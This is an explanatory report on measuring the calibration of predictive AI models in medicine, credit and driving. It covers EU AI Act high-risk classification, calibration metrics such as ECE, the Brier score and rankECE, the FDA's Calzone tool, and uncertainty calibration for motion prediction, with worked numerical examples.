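# Measuring calibration improvements in high-risk AI models, and whether they reduce safety-critical errors

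## Calibrated probabilities, high-risk systems and safety-critical errors

A predicted probability is a number between 0 and 1 that a model gives for an event nobody can yet see: that a patient has cancer, that a borrower will default within a year, that a pedestrian will step into the road in the next two seconds. A model is calibrated when these numbers agree with how often the events happen. If it gives 20% to each of a thousand patients, about 200 of them should turn out to have the disease. Written out, with Y = 1 when the event happens and Y = 0 when it does not, calibration requires

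P(Y = 1 | prediction = p) = p

for every value p that the model gives out.

Doctors, lenders and braking software act on the probabilities that models report, so a wrong probability can do harm. If a model reports a 2% risk for patients whose true risk is 20%, doctors may send home people who needed a biopsy. Correcting the probability sometimes prevents the harm, but the outcome also depends on a decision rule and often on a person. A correction can leave every decision unchanged, or change decisions in a way that produces more missed cases.

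Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so whether one patient has cancer cannot show that a prediction of 20% was wrong for that patient. Calibration also depends on how the event is defined. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses the example of a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained at some point during the day on about 40% of similar days in the past, but the words allow other readings. A collision risk of 1% is also unclear unless it specifies whether it covers the next second or the whole trip. Calibration depends on the population too, so a model that is calibrated in a screening programme, where few people are ill, may be poorly calibrated in a specialist clinic, where many are.

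### Ranking cases and getting the numbers right

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank cases with the event above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

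A model can have either property without the other. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer, and three invented models:

| Model | Predictions | What happened | AUC | Calibrated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect-ranking | 40% for 100 patients, 30% for 900 | All of the 100 have cancer, none of the 900 | 1.0 | No |
| Average-risk | 10% for all 1,000 | 100 have cancer | 0.5 | Yes |
| Two-group | 40% for 200 patients, 2.5% for 800 | 80 of the 200 have cancer, 20 of the 800 | 0.83 | Yes |

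The perfect-ranking model never ranks a healthy patient above a sick one, but it assigns a 30% risk of cancer to a group in which nobody has it. Its predictions add up to 310 cancers when there are only 100. The AUC does not reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every prediction from a calibrated model would make it miscalibrated without changing its AUC.

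The average-risk model is calibrated, since 10% of the people who get a 10% prediction do have cancer, but it gives every patient the same prediction and so cannot tell them apart. A developer could build it from last year's case count without looking at any scans. A good calibration result therefore means little on its own. The expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed rates) is zero for this model, whereas the Brier score (the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome) reflects both calibration and how well a model separates the cases.

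### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

The system or its user decides to act when the probability is at or above a threshold. A miss, or false negative, is an event that the system failed to flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag with no corresponding event.

If the clinic refers every patient whose predicted risk is 5% or more, it will send all 1,000 patients for further tests under both the perfect-ranking and average-risk models, with 900 false alarms and no missed cancers. Under the two-group model, it will refer 200 patients, 80 with cancer and 120 without, and miss 20 cancers. If the threshold is raised to 35%, the perfect-ranking model makes no errors, though its calibration is as bad as before, and the average-risk model misses every cancer.

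A clinic that sets its threshold from the distribution of a particular model's scores can do well even if those scores are miscalibrated. Miscalibration becomes a problem when the threshold comes from outside, such as a medical guideline that recommends referral at 5% risk, because the outcome then has to occur in about 5% of patients whose predicted risk is 5%.

For any one model, lowering the threshold can reduce misses only by adding false alarms, and a sensible threshold depends on how bad each error is. The harm from each error differs greatly across the three fields where calibration matters most here.

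In a cancer test, a miss can delay treatment until the disease has spread. A false alarm leads to more imaging, perhaps a biopsy, and some weeks of worry. Most people would accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, but not an unlimited number, because biopsies carry risks and clinics have limited time.

In a loan decision, the event being predicted is default. If the model misses a default, the lender grants the loan and loses part of the money. In a false alarm, the lender turns away someone who would have repaid. The lender loses the interest, which is usually much less than the amount lent, but the applicant may lose a home or a business. A threshold that minimises the lender's cost doesn't reflect the applicant's loss unless someone includes it in the calculation.

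In automatic braking, the difference in harm between a miss and a false alarm is smaller than it looks. A miss may mean that the car hits a pedestrian, but a false alarm makes it brake hard when the road ahead is clear, which can cause a crash at motorway speed with a lorry close behind. The software also decides whether to brake many times a second, so even a very low rate of false alarms adds up over a journey.

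### Three outcomes that can come apart

Someone who claims that better calibration has made a system safer may have any of three results in mind:

- **Lower calibration error:** the predicted probabilities agree more closely with how often the events happen.
- **Lower expected cost:** the decisions made with the predictions cost less on average, once each miss and each false alarm has a price.
- **Fewer safety-critical errors:** fewer of the errors that can cause serious harm, such as a missed cancer or a collision. In credit the nearest counterpart is a costly lending error.

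The same 1,000 patients show that better calibration can lead to more missed cancers. Referring patients at a 5% risk means accepting 19 unnecessary referrals to find one cancer, so a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 19. Suppose the two-group model at first overstated the risks, giving 60% for the smaller group and 25% for the larger. Both estimates were above 5%, so the clinic referred everyone and missed no cancers. Recalibration (adjusting a trained model's probabilities without retraining it) lowers the estimates to 40% and 2.5%. The clinic then stops referring the larger group and misses the 20 people in it who have cancer.

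| Change | Calibration error | Total cost | Missed cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated risks (60% and 25%) corrected to 40% and 2.5% | Falls to zero | Falls from 900 to 500 | Rise from 0 to 20 |
| Understated risks (3% and 0.1%) corrected to 40% and 2.5% | Falls to zero | Falls from 1,900 to 500 | Fall from 100 to 20 |
| Threshold of the calibrated two-group model lowered from 5% to 2% | Stays at zero | Rises from 500 to 900 | Fall from 20 to 0 |
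| Perfect-ranking model corrected to 100% and 0%, threshold kept at 35% | Falls to zero | Stays at 0 | Stay at 0 |

Whether recalibration prevents missed cases depends on the direction of the original error. If the model understated risk, correcting it brings more sick people above the referral threshold. Correcting a model that overstated risk moves some sick people below the threshold. In the clinic's case, this spares 780 healthy people a needless referral but leaves 20 patients with missed cancers. That is an improvement by the clinic's own weights, though probably not a gain in safety for those 20 patients.

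The three outcomes also require different evidence. Researchers can compute calibration error from stored predictions and known results. To compute expected cost, they also need a decision threshold and a weight for each kind of error, and people may disagree about the weights. To count dangerous errors, they need to know how the doctor, lender or vehicle acted on the prediction, since a doctor, for example, may overrule the model. A car that brakes earlier also changes what the pedestrian and the driver behind do next, and recordings of past traffic don't capture those changed reactions.

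### What "high-risk" means in the EU AI Act

"High-risk" is a legal term in the European Union. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. However, according to Dhiman (2026) in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a system's tier depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a predefined list. Gasiola and colleagues searched documents from the Act's impact assessment to later Commission guidance and found no official method of calculating risk. Credit models are therefore placed in the same tier whether they are well or badly calibrated.

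A system can fall into the high-risk tier in two ways. The first is through product safety law. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law must require a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body) for that product. The second is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and access to essential services. A provider can take an Annex III system out of the tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm.

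The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act, postponing the high-risk rules and narrowing what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. The European Commission interprets failure to include wrong outputs, both false negatives and false positives, which fits the braking case well. Purely financial loss does not count as endangerment.

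The AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk when product law requires an outside body to assess it, which for most medical software means Class IIa (the second-lowest of four main risk classes) and above. The Act's requirements apply to such devices from 2 August 2028. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that these requirements will add to the existing duties under medical device law, not replace them. However, the 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit individual requirements where device law already protects people equally well.

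Credit scoring is classified as high-risk under Annex III of the Act, and the rules apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of scores that support decisions on consumer credit or mortgages, including scores that a credit agency passes on to a lender. It excludes systems used only to monitor existing loans for internal prudential purposes. Evidence from a bank's recalibration of default probabilities may therefore concern a model that the Act does not classify as high-risk.

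**Vehicles** can contain AI systems that are high-risk in law but to which most of the Act does not apply directly, because vehicle type-approval law is in Section B of the Act's Annex I. The European Commission gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component. The maker may intend it as a convenience, but a system that steers unexpectedly could cause a collision. The European Union expects the sectoral laws to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". The 2026 amendment also moved machinery, which covers many industrial robots, to Section B, and AI requirements specific to machinery are to apply by 2 August 2028.

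Article 15 is the requirement closest to calibration. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it. The article does not mention calibration, and the 2026 amendment did not change its wording. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define accuracy either. Technical standards could fill the gap, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with an update from October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. On the wording of Article 15 alone, a provider could perhaps declare only an AUC. The buyer would then know how well the model ranks patients or borrowers, but not whether events it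 gives a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time.

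## Measuring the calibration of a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", and usually gives a probability for each class. Every measure of its calibration combines many cases, but measures differ in how they combine cases and in how they turn the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies into a number.

An invented test set of 1,000 patients makes the differences visible. The model gives only three distinct predictions:

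| Predicted risk | Patients | Predicted events | Observed events | Observed rate (95% interval) | Observed minus predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 28 | 4% (2.8–5.7%) | +2 points |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 16 | 8% (5.0–12.6%) | −12 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 45% (35.6–54.8%) | −15 points |
| All | 1,000 | 114 | 89 | 8.9% (7.3–10.8%) | −2.5 points |

The model overestimates risk on average, since its predictions add up to 114 events and only 89 occurred. But it underestimates risk for the 700 low-risk patients, who had twice as many events as predicted. None of the intervals contains the predicted rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps.

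### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, plots each group's average prediction on the horizontal axis and its observed rate on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In the example, the low-risk group lies slightly above the diagonal, where the model understates risk, and the other two groups lie below it.

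Most real models give a slightly different probability to every case, so drawing the diagram requires sorting the predictions into bins. The bins can have equal widths, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, or hold equal numbers of cases. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an early example, a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, but a gap of that size means little with only 15 forecasts. Silva Filho and colleagues also warn against plotting each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the bin's average prediction. That can make a perfectly calibrated model look wrong by up to half a bin's width.

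A smooth curve fitted through the individual outcomes avoids bins but needs plenty of data. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. By that standard, the 89 events in the example are too few for a precise curve. Even in a large dataset, the curve can depart from the diagonal where there are few predictions. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, warns against giving much weight to those parts of the curve.

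Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a calibration plot with confidence intervals the key tool for assessing calibration, because one model can understate some risks and overstate others, which a single number does not reveal. However, a plot is less useful for comparing many models, and its appearance still depends on the bins or the smoothing.

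### Expected and maximum calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Let N be the number of cases and n_k the number in bin k. With p_k for the average prediction in the bin and o_k for the observed rate,

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |o_k − p_k|

where the sum runs over all bins. The example gives

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.014 + 0.024 + 0.015 = 0.053

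so the predictions are off by 5.3 percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.15.

MCE looks attractive for safety work because it describes the worst case, but a nearly empty bin can determine it. If a bin contains only one patient, who is healthy but was given a 90% probability of disease, MCE is at least 0.9. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that recalibrating a model that predicts income from census data cut ECE from 0.070 to 0.008 but left MCE at about 0.94. A sparse bin probably kept MCE high.

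ECE is more stable, but for the same model and patients it can change with the number and placement of the bins. Ten equal-width bins keep the three groups in the example separate and give an ECE of 0.053. With two bins divided at 50%, the 2% and 20% groups share a bin of 900 patients with 54 predicted events and 44 observed ones. The shortfall in the 2% group cancels most of the excess prediction in the 20% group, and ECE drops to 0.025. If the two bins are divided at 10% instead, ECE is again 0.053, because the two groups that now share a bin both have overstated risks.

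ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. Even a perfectly calibrated model will by chance have slightly too many events in some bins and too few in others, and these gaps don't cancel out because ECE uses their absolute values. A perfectly calibrated model with the same three predictions would have an average ECE of about 0.011 when tested on 1,000 patients and about 0.036 when tested on 100. More bins increase the bias. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculated this bias for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected value with K equal-width bins and n cases is about K/(6n) rather than zero. For 10 bins and 100 cases that is 0.017, the same as if every bin were wrong by 13 percentage points. ECE values from test sets of different sizes are therefore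 hard to compare.

The weighting by group size is probably a bigger problem for safety. Suppose a test set of 1,000 patients includes 10 with a predicted risk of 10%, nine of whom turn out to have the disease, and the model is calibrated for everyone else. The gap for those 10 patients is 80 points, but it adds only 0.008 to ECE. ECE also uses absolute gaps, which can make errors at low probabilities look small. Predicting 2% when the actual rate is 4% counts the same as predicting 50% when the actual rate is 52%, although in the first case the disease is twice as common as predicted.

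ECE also does not depend on the direction of an error. Reversing every gap in the example gives the three groups 0, 64 and 75 events, 139 in total. ECE is still 0.053, but the model now predicts 25 events too few instead of 25 too many.

The direction of miscalibration can mean two things. A model overestimates risk when its predictions are higher than the observed rates. It is overconfident when its predictions are too close to 0 or 1. A prediction of 2% for patients with an observed rate of 4% underestimates the risk and is also overconfident, because it is too close to 0.

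### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians often describe calibration with two numbers that do separate these directions. They fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the predictions:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

The calibration intercept is the estimate of a when b is fixed at 1. An intercept of 0 means the predicted total is right, a negative intercept means the model overstates risk on average, and a positive intercept means it understates risk on average. The calibration slope is the estimate of b when a and b are estimated together. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

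In the example, the intercept is about −0.39, so the model overstates risk overall, and the slope is about 0.67, so it is also overconfident. Multiplying all the predicted odds by 0.68 would correct the total, but the predictions would still be too spread out.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues report results for the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of them with a malignant tumour, the AUC was 0.91, so the model ranked the women very well. But there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. The calibration intercept was 0.81 and the slope was 0.93, close to 1, so ADNEX understated the risk by a similar amount on the log-odds scale for most women.

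Intercept and slope need no bins and work in fairly small samples, but they can describe only a straight line on the log-odds scale. The best such line for the 1,000 patients changes the three predictions to 3.2%, 15% and 37%. The middle group's prediction would still be almost twice its observed rate of 8%. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues point out that a model can have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 even when its calibration curve is far from the diagonal.

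### The integrated calibration index

The integrated calibration index (ICI) is ECE with a smooth curve in place of bins. If f(p) is the event rate that the curve gives for a prediction of p, then

ICI = (1/N) × Σ |f(p_i) − p_i|

with the sum over all N cases. The usual curve is a loess curve, which fits many small regressions to neighbouring predictions. ICI removes the arbitrary jumps at the edges of bins, but its value depends on the curve. A curve that passes through all three observed rates in the example gives an ICI of 0.053, the same as ECE. The logistic line from the slope calculation gives 0.041. Like ECE, ICI has no sign and says little about small groups.

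Loess is also slow on large datasets. The Ontario mortality study replaced it with 100 bins and took the weighted average of their gaps, which is an ECE. Using 100 bins is reasonable with data on a whole population, but a sample of 1,000 patients would put only about ten in each bin.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score compares each prediction with its own outcome, so it needs no bins:

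Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the example, the squared differences add up to 27.16 for the low-risk group, 17.60 for the middle group and 27.00 for the high-risk group. Divided by 1,000, the total gives a Brier score of 0.0718. (The original definition from 1950 sums over both classes and gives twice this value, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.)

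Only a small part of this score is due to miscalibration. With ō for the overall event rate, 0.089 here, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (p_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − ō)²

uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is high when the groups have very different event rates. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. The split is exact here because everyone in a group has the same prediction. It is only approximate when bins mix different predictions.

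| Group | Contribution to ECE | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.0140 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 |
| 20% | 0.0240 | 0.0029 | 0.0000 |
| 60% | 0.0150 | 0.0023 | 0.0130 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.0530 | 0.0054 | 0.0147 |

Uncertainty is 0.0811, so the Brier score is 0.0054 − 0.0147 + 0.0811 = 0.0718. Perfect recalibration would remove the reliability term of 0.0054 and lower the score to 0.0664. Because the reliability term squares the gaps between predicted and observed rates, it gives small gaps less weight than ECE does. The low-risk group, where the disease is twice as common as predicted, accounts for 26% of ECE but only 5% of the reliability term.

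An advantage of the Brier score over ECE is that it is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. A model that gives all 1,000 patients the average risk of 8.9% has a better ECE than the three-group model (zero against 0.053) but a worse Brier score (0.0811 against 0.0718). Silva Filho and colleagues therefore recommend reporting calibration errors together with a proper scoring rule.

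A lower Brier score does not show that calibration improved, since better ranking also lowers it. The score also depends on how common the event is. A model that always predicts the overall rate scores 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.09 when 10% do. Dividing a model's score by this baseline helps correct for that dependence. The three-group model's score is 11.5% below the constant prediction's 0.0811.

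Risk differences among patients with the same prediction are hard to detect with any of these measures. Suppose the 700 low-risk patients include 100 smokers, and all 28 events occur among them. The smokers' event rate is 28% and the rate for the other 600 is zero, but ECE, the slope and the Brier score are unchanged. Even after recalibration to 4%, the model would give both subgroups the same wrong risk, an error known as grouping loss. A model that separated the smokers would have a lower Brier score, but nobody could tell that from the present model's score. Separate reliability diagrams for smokers and non-smokers would show the difference in risk.

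### Top-label and class-by-class calibration

With more than two classes, researchers have to decide which probabilities to check. Top-label calibration, which Silva Filho and colleagues call confidence calibration, concerns only the class with the highest probability. Among cases where that class is given 80%, it should be correct 80% of the time. Class-by-class calibration requires each class's probabilities to match its observed rate. A still stricter definition covers the whole set of probabilities at once, but testing it requires so many bins that most would be empty.

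Top-label calibration can hide a dangerous error even with two classes. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of cancer for 100 patients, and 20 of them have it. It predicts a 90% risk for another 100, and all of them have it. The top label is "no cancer" for the first 100 and "cancer" for the rest, with 90% confidence for every patient. It is correct for 80 + 100 = 180 of the 200 patients, or 90%, so the top-label ECE is zero. For the cancer class alone, ECE is 0.10, and cancer is twice as common in the low-risk group as the model predicted.

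For a clinic, class-by-class calibration is usually more relevant than top-label calibration, since a 30% chance of cancer matters even when the top label is "benign". But it doesn't guarantee top-label calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a set of 40 cases in which a model is perfectly calibrated for each of three classes. In 20 of those cases, the model gives its top label a probability of 40%, but the label is correct only 35% of the time.

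Top-label ECE became the standard for neural networks after Guo and colleagues used it in 2017. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes its faults. It ignores every class except the predicted one, and it uses fixed bins of equal width. Neural networks tend to give probabilities close to 1, so one or two bins hold most of the cases and largely determine the result. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can also cancel out, as in the two-bin version of the 1,000-patient example.

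Their experiments showed that these choices could reverse a conclusion. They took a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and recalibrated it with histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the accuracy observed in its bin.

| Error on ImageNet | Before recalibration | Histogram binning | Histogram binning for each class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-label ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
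| Class-by-class ECE | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Ordinary histogram binning reduced top-label ECE by 78%, while the class-specific version increased it. The class-specific version reduced class-by-class ECE more than ordinary binning did, which reduced it by only 19%. Ordinary binning adjusts almost exactly the quantity that top-label ECE measures, so we should expect it to do well on that metric.

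Nixon and colleagues also ranked ten models with many variants of the metric. On a set of handwritten digits, the average correlation between two rankings was between 0.1 and 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order. They recommended checking every class, using bins with equal numbers of cases, and squaring the gaps. Their image classifiers are old, but the metric's faults come from its arithmetic and apply to any model. Squaring the gaps suits safety work less well, because it shrinks errors at low probabilities, as it did for the 700 low-risk patients.

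### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) mostly sorts the many existing metrics into categories. Two recent proposals address ECE's dependence on bins and its failure to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

In September 2026, Chatterjee and Barber proposed rankECE, which uses no bins. It sorts the cases by predicted probability, takes the difference between outcome and prediction for each case, and multiplies the differences of neighbouring cases:

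rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (y_i − p_i) × (y_{i+1} − p_{i+1})

where i numbers the sorted cases and the sum runs from 1 to n − 1. If the model is calibrated, each difference is zero on average and so are the products. If it is wrong by an amount r at some probability, two neighbours both differ from their predictions by r on average, and their product averages r². The chance parts of the two outcomes are independent, so they do not build up as they do in a bin. As the sample grows, rankECE approaches the average squared calibration error, which for the 1,000 patients is the reliability term of 0.0054.

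No method can estimate that error accurately for every possible model, however much data there is. When almost every case has its own predicted probability, there is only one outcome for each probability, and the true error could jump up and down between neighbouring values. Chatterjee and Barber prove that rankECE does not overstate the error on average, and understates it only slightly unless the error fluctuates strongly. In their test case, the model's predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points, and the error alternates between positive and negative, completing 25 cycles over the range of predictions. The true squared error is 0.04, but an estimate from ten bins can be at most 0.016. This model is artificial, and they expect most real classifiers to have smoother errors.

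They also tested four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, with samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. RankECE came closer to the reference value than binned ECE did. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but not for the other two, and one bin per 20 reviews gave values that were too high at every sample size. A weakness of this test is that the reference value was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate, based on 50,000 reviews. They compared rankECE with a known true value only in the simulations.

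Like ECE, RankECE averages over all cases and does not show whether predictions are too high or too low. The basic formula assumes that no two predictions are equal, so the 1,000-patient example would need the extended version from the paper's appendix. For a perfectly calibrated model with predictions spread much like those in the example, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 0.003 with 1,000 patients, so an error of 0.0054 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

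The Entropic Calibration Difference (ECD) of Sumler and colleagues has a sign. For two classes,

ECD = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i) × log(p_i / (1 − p_i))

Positive ECD values indicate overconfidence and negative values underconfidence. The idea comes from target tracking, where a tracker that underestimates the uncertainty in an aircraft's position can lose the aircraft. Sumler and colleagues consider overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence and call a model "safely" calibrated if its ECD shows no significant overconfidence.

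For the 1,000 patients, the low-risk group contributes 0.054 to ECD, the middle group −0.033 and the high-risk group 0.006, for a total of 0.027. If all the gaps are reversed, ECD becomes −0.027, but ECE is 0.053 in both cases. Sumler and colleagues tested a model that predicts which customers will leave a telephone company, in its original form and after two kinds of recalibration. All three versions had an ECE within the range that chance could explain, but all three were significantly overconfident when measured by ECD.

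The word "safe" is too strong, though. In the reversed example, patients with a predicted risk of 60% have an event rate of 75%. Sumler and colleagues count this underconfidence as the safer fault, yet it understates a serious risk. The model is overconfident about patients with a 20% prediction, whose event rate is 32%, but the large low-risk group outweighs them in the total. A model that gives every patient 50% has an ECD of zero, whatever the disease rate. ECD is useful alongside a reliability diagram, but it is risky to rely on it alone.

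### Calzone, the FDA's calibration tool

Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have put most of these measures into one Python package, Calzone (Fan, Pennello and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a file with the model's probabilities and the true classes. Calzone then draws a reliability diagram with confidence intervals and computes ECE, MCE, ICI, and the calibration intercept and slope. The user can choose equal-width or equal-count bins, and top-label or class-by-class calculation. Calzone can also give a confidence interval for each metric by bootstrapping, or recomputing the metric on many random resamples of the data. If the file marks subgroups, such as smokers and non-smokers, Calzone repeats the calculations for each.

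Calzone includes two statistical tests of whether a model is calibrated. For each bin, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test divides the squared difference between the observed and predicted numbers of events by its expected variance, then adds up the results. Spiegelhalter's Z-test compares the Brier score with the score expected if all the predicted probabilities were right. Testing whether a change in a metric after recalibration is real is a separate problem.

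On the 1,000 patients, the two tests give conflicting results. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic is 41.7, where a calibrated model would average about 3. Spiegelhalter's Z is only 0.41, below the 1.96 that usually counts as significant. Z is low because the actual Brier score, 0.0718, is close to the expected 0.0697, as the middle group's underconfidence nearly cancels the overconfidence of the other two. A developer who ran only the Z-test would miss the miscalibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues nevertheless advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, because it doesn't show the size or direction of the error and often misses miscalibration in small samples.

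Users should also be careful with the Calzone paper's explanation of the slope and intercept. Fan and colleagues write that a slope above 1 indicates overconfidence at high probabilities and that a positive intercept indicates overconfidence in general. Van Calster and colleagues say the opposite in both of their papers, and the arithmetic in the example supports them. The overconfident model has a slope of 0.67, and its intercept is negative because it overstates the total.

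Calzone can also adjust for prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. If a developer trained a model on data where half the patients were ill, and a clinic where 10% are ill uses it, the predictions will be too high. The adjustment multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. In this example the ratio is 1/9, so a prediction of 50% becomes 10%. The adjustment is correct only if nothing apart from the prevalence has changed.

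In May 2026 the FDA added the package to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, for uses such as computer-aided diagnosis and risk prediction. The entry sets no limit on acceptable calibration error, but it warns that the metrics can be misleading if the labels are wrong or the test population is unlike the intended patients. In *Welcome to the documentation for calzone*, Fan and Cao consider the metrics meaningless without representative data.

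## Measuring the calibration of models that predict or control movement

ECE compares the predicted probability of an event with how often the event happens. A prediction that a pedestrian will be 12.4 metres ahead in two seconds doesn't define a suitable event, because the pedestrian will almost never be at exactly 12.4 metres, and an error of 10 centimetres matters much less than an error of 3 metres. To measure calibration, researchers need a model that predicts a range or a distribution, or they have to define an event, such as "the car is still on the track".

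Many models of movement output only a single value. Hoffmann and Klein (2021), in *Marginally calibrated response distributions for end-to-end learning in autonomous driving*, note that networks which turn camera images directly into a steering angle usually output one angle and no uncertainty. They fitted distributions to two such networks, trained on highway driving. The standard score for predicted paths is the average distance between predicted and actual positions, which does not measure uncertainty. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) found little work on calibrating the uncertainty that motion models output. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting coverage and calibration error alongside accuracy.

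### Interval coverage

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals or regions. If a model is calibrated, its 90% regions have a coverage of about 90%.

Suppose a model predicts where each of 200 pedestrians will be in two seconds and draws a circle around each prediction that should contain the true position with 90% probability. If only 140 pedestrians end up inside their circles, coverage is 70% and the model is overconfident. A planner that relies on the circles allows for 20 pedestrians outside them, but there are 60.

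For one common kind of path predictor, we can work out how much too small the circles are. These models output a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution around the predicted position. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, check such a model by measuring each error in predicted standard deviations and squaring it. If the Gaussian is right, the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the share of true positions with a squared distance of at most c is

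1 − e^(−c/2)

A 90% region needs c = 4.61, which is a radius of 2.15 standard deviations. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the circle has a radius of 1.07 metres. If this circle holds only 70% of outcomes, its radius is 1.55 true standard deviations, so the true standard deviation must be about 0.69 metres. The 90% circle should have had a radius of 1.48 metres.

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) explains that a robot planning its path around such regions may collide if they are too small, even though its plan looked safe, and may be too cautious to finish its task if they are too large.

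Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* that high coverage is easy to achieve with huge regions. Coverage therefore means little without the width of the regions. It is also an average, so it can hide differences between groups. Suppose 160 of the 200 pedestrians walk straight on and 40 turn, perhaps into the road. If 156 of those who walk straight on and 24 of those who turn stay inside their circles, overall coverage is 180 out of 200, or exactly 90%, but coverage for those who turn is only 60%.

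Coverage can be lower for a whole path than for each step. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues predict 12 positions over 4.8 seconds. If each step had 90% coverage and misses were independent, the whole path would stay inside its circles only 28% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because someone outside one circle is likely to be outside the next, but it can't exceed 90%.

### Quantile calibration

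A single interval checks only one level of probability. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, require every quantile to be right. If q_p is the value that the outcome should stay below with probability p, then

P(Y ≤ q_p) = p for all p from 0 to 1

In one example, only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95% quantile, rather than about 95. Plotting the observed share of outcomes below each predicted quantile against that quantile's level gives a reliability diagram for continuous quantities. Summing the squared gaps between the observed shares and the levels gives a calibration error.

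Quantile calibration can reveal a dangerous error that interval coverage misses. For example, a model might predict the braking distance for 100 stops, with a 90% interval from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The car stops within the interval 90 times, and the other 10 stops are all longer than the upper limit. Coverage is exactly 90%, but stops longer than the upper limit are twice as common as predicted.

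Like the average-risk model in the clinic, a model that predicts the same distribution for every stop may have correct quantiles even though it can't distinguish a wet road from a dry one. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness, using the variance of the predicted distributions.

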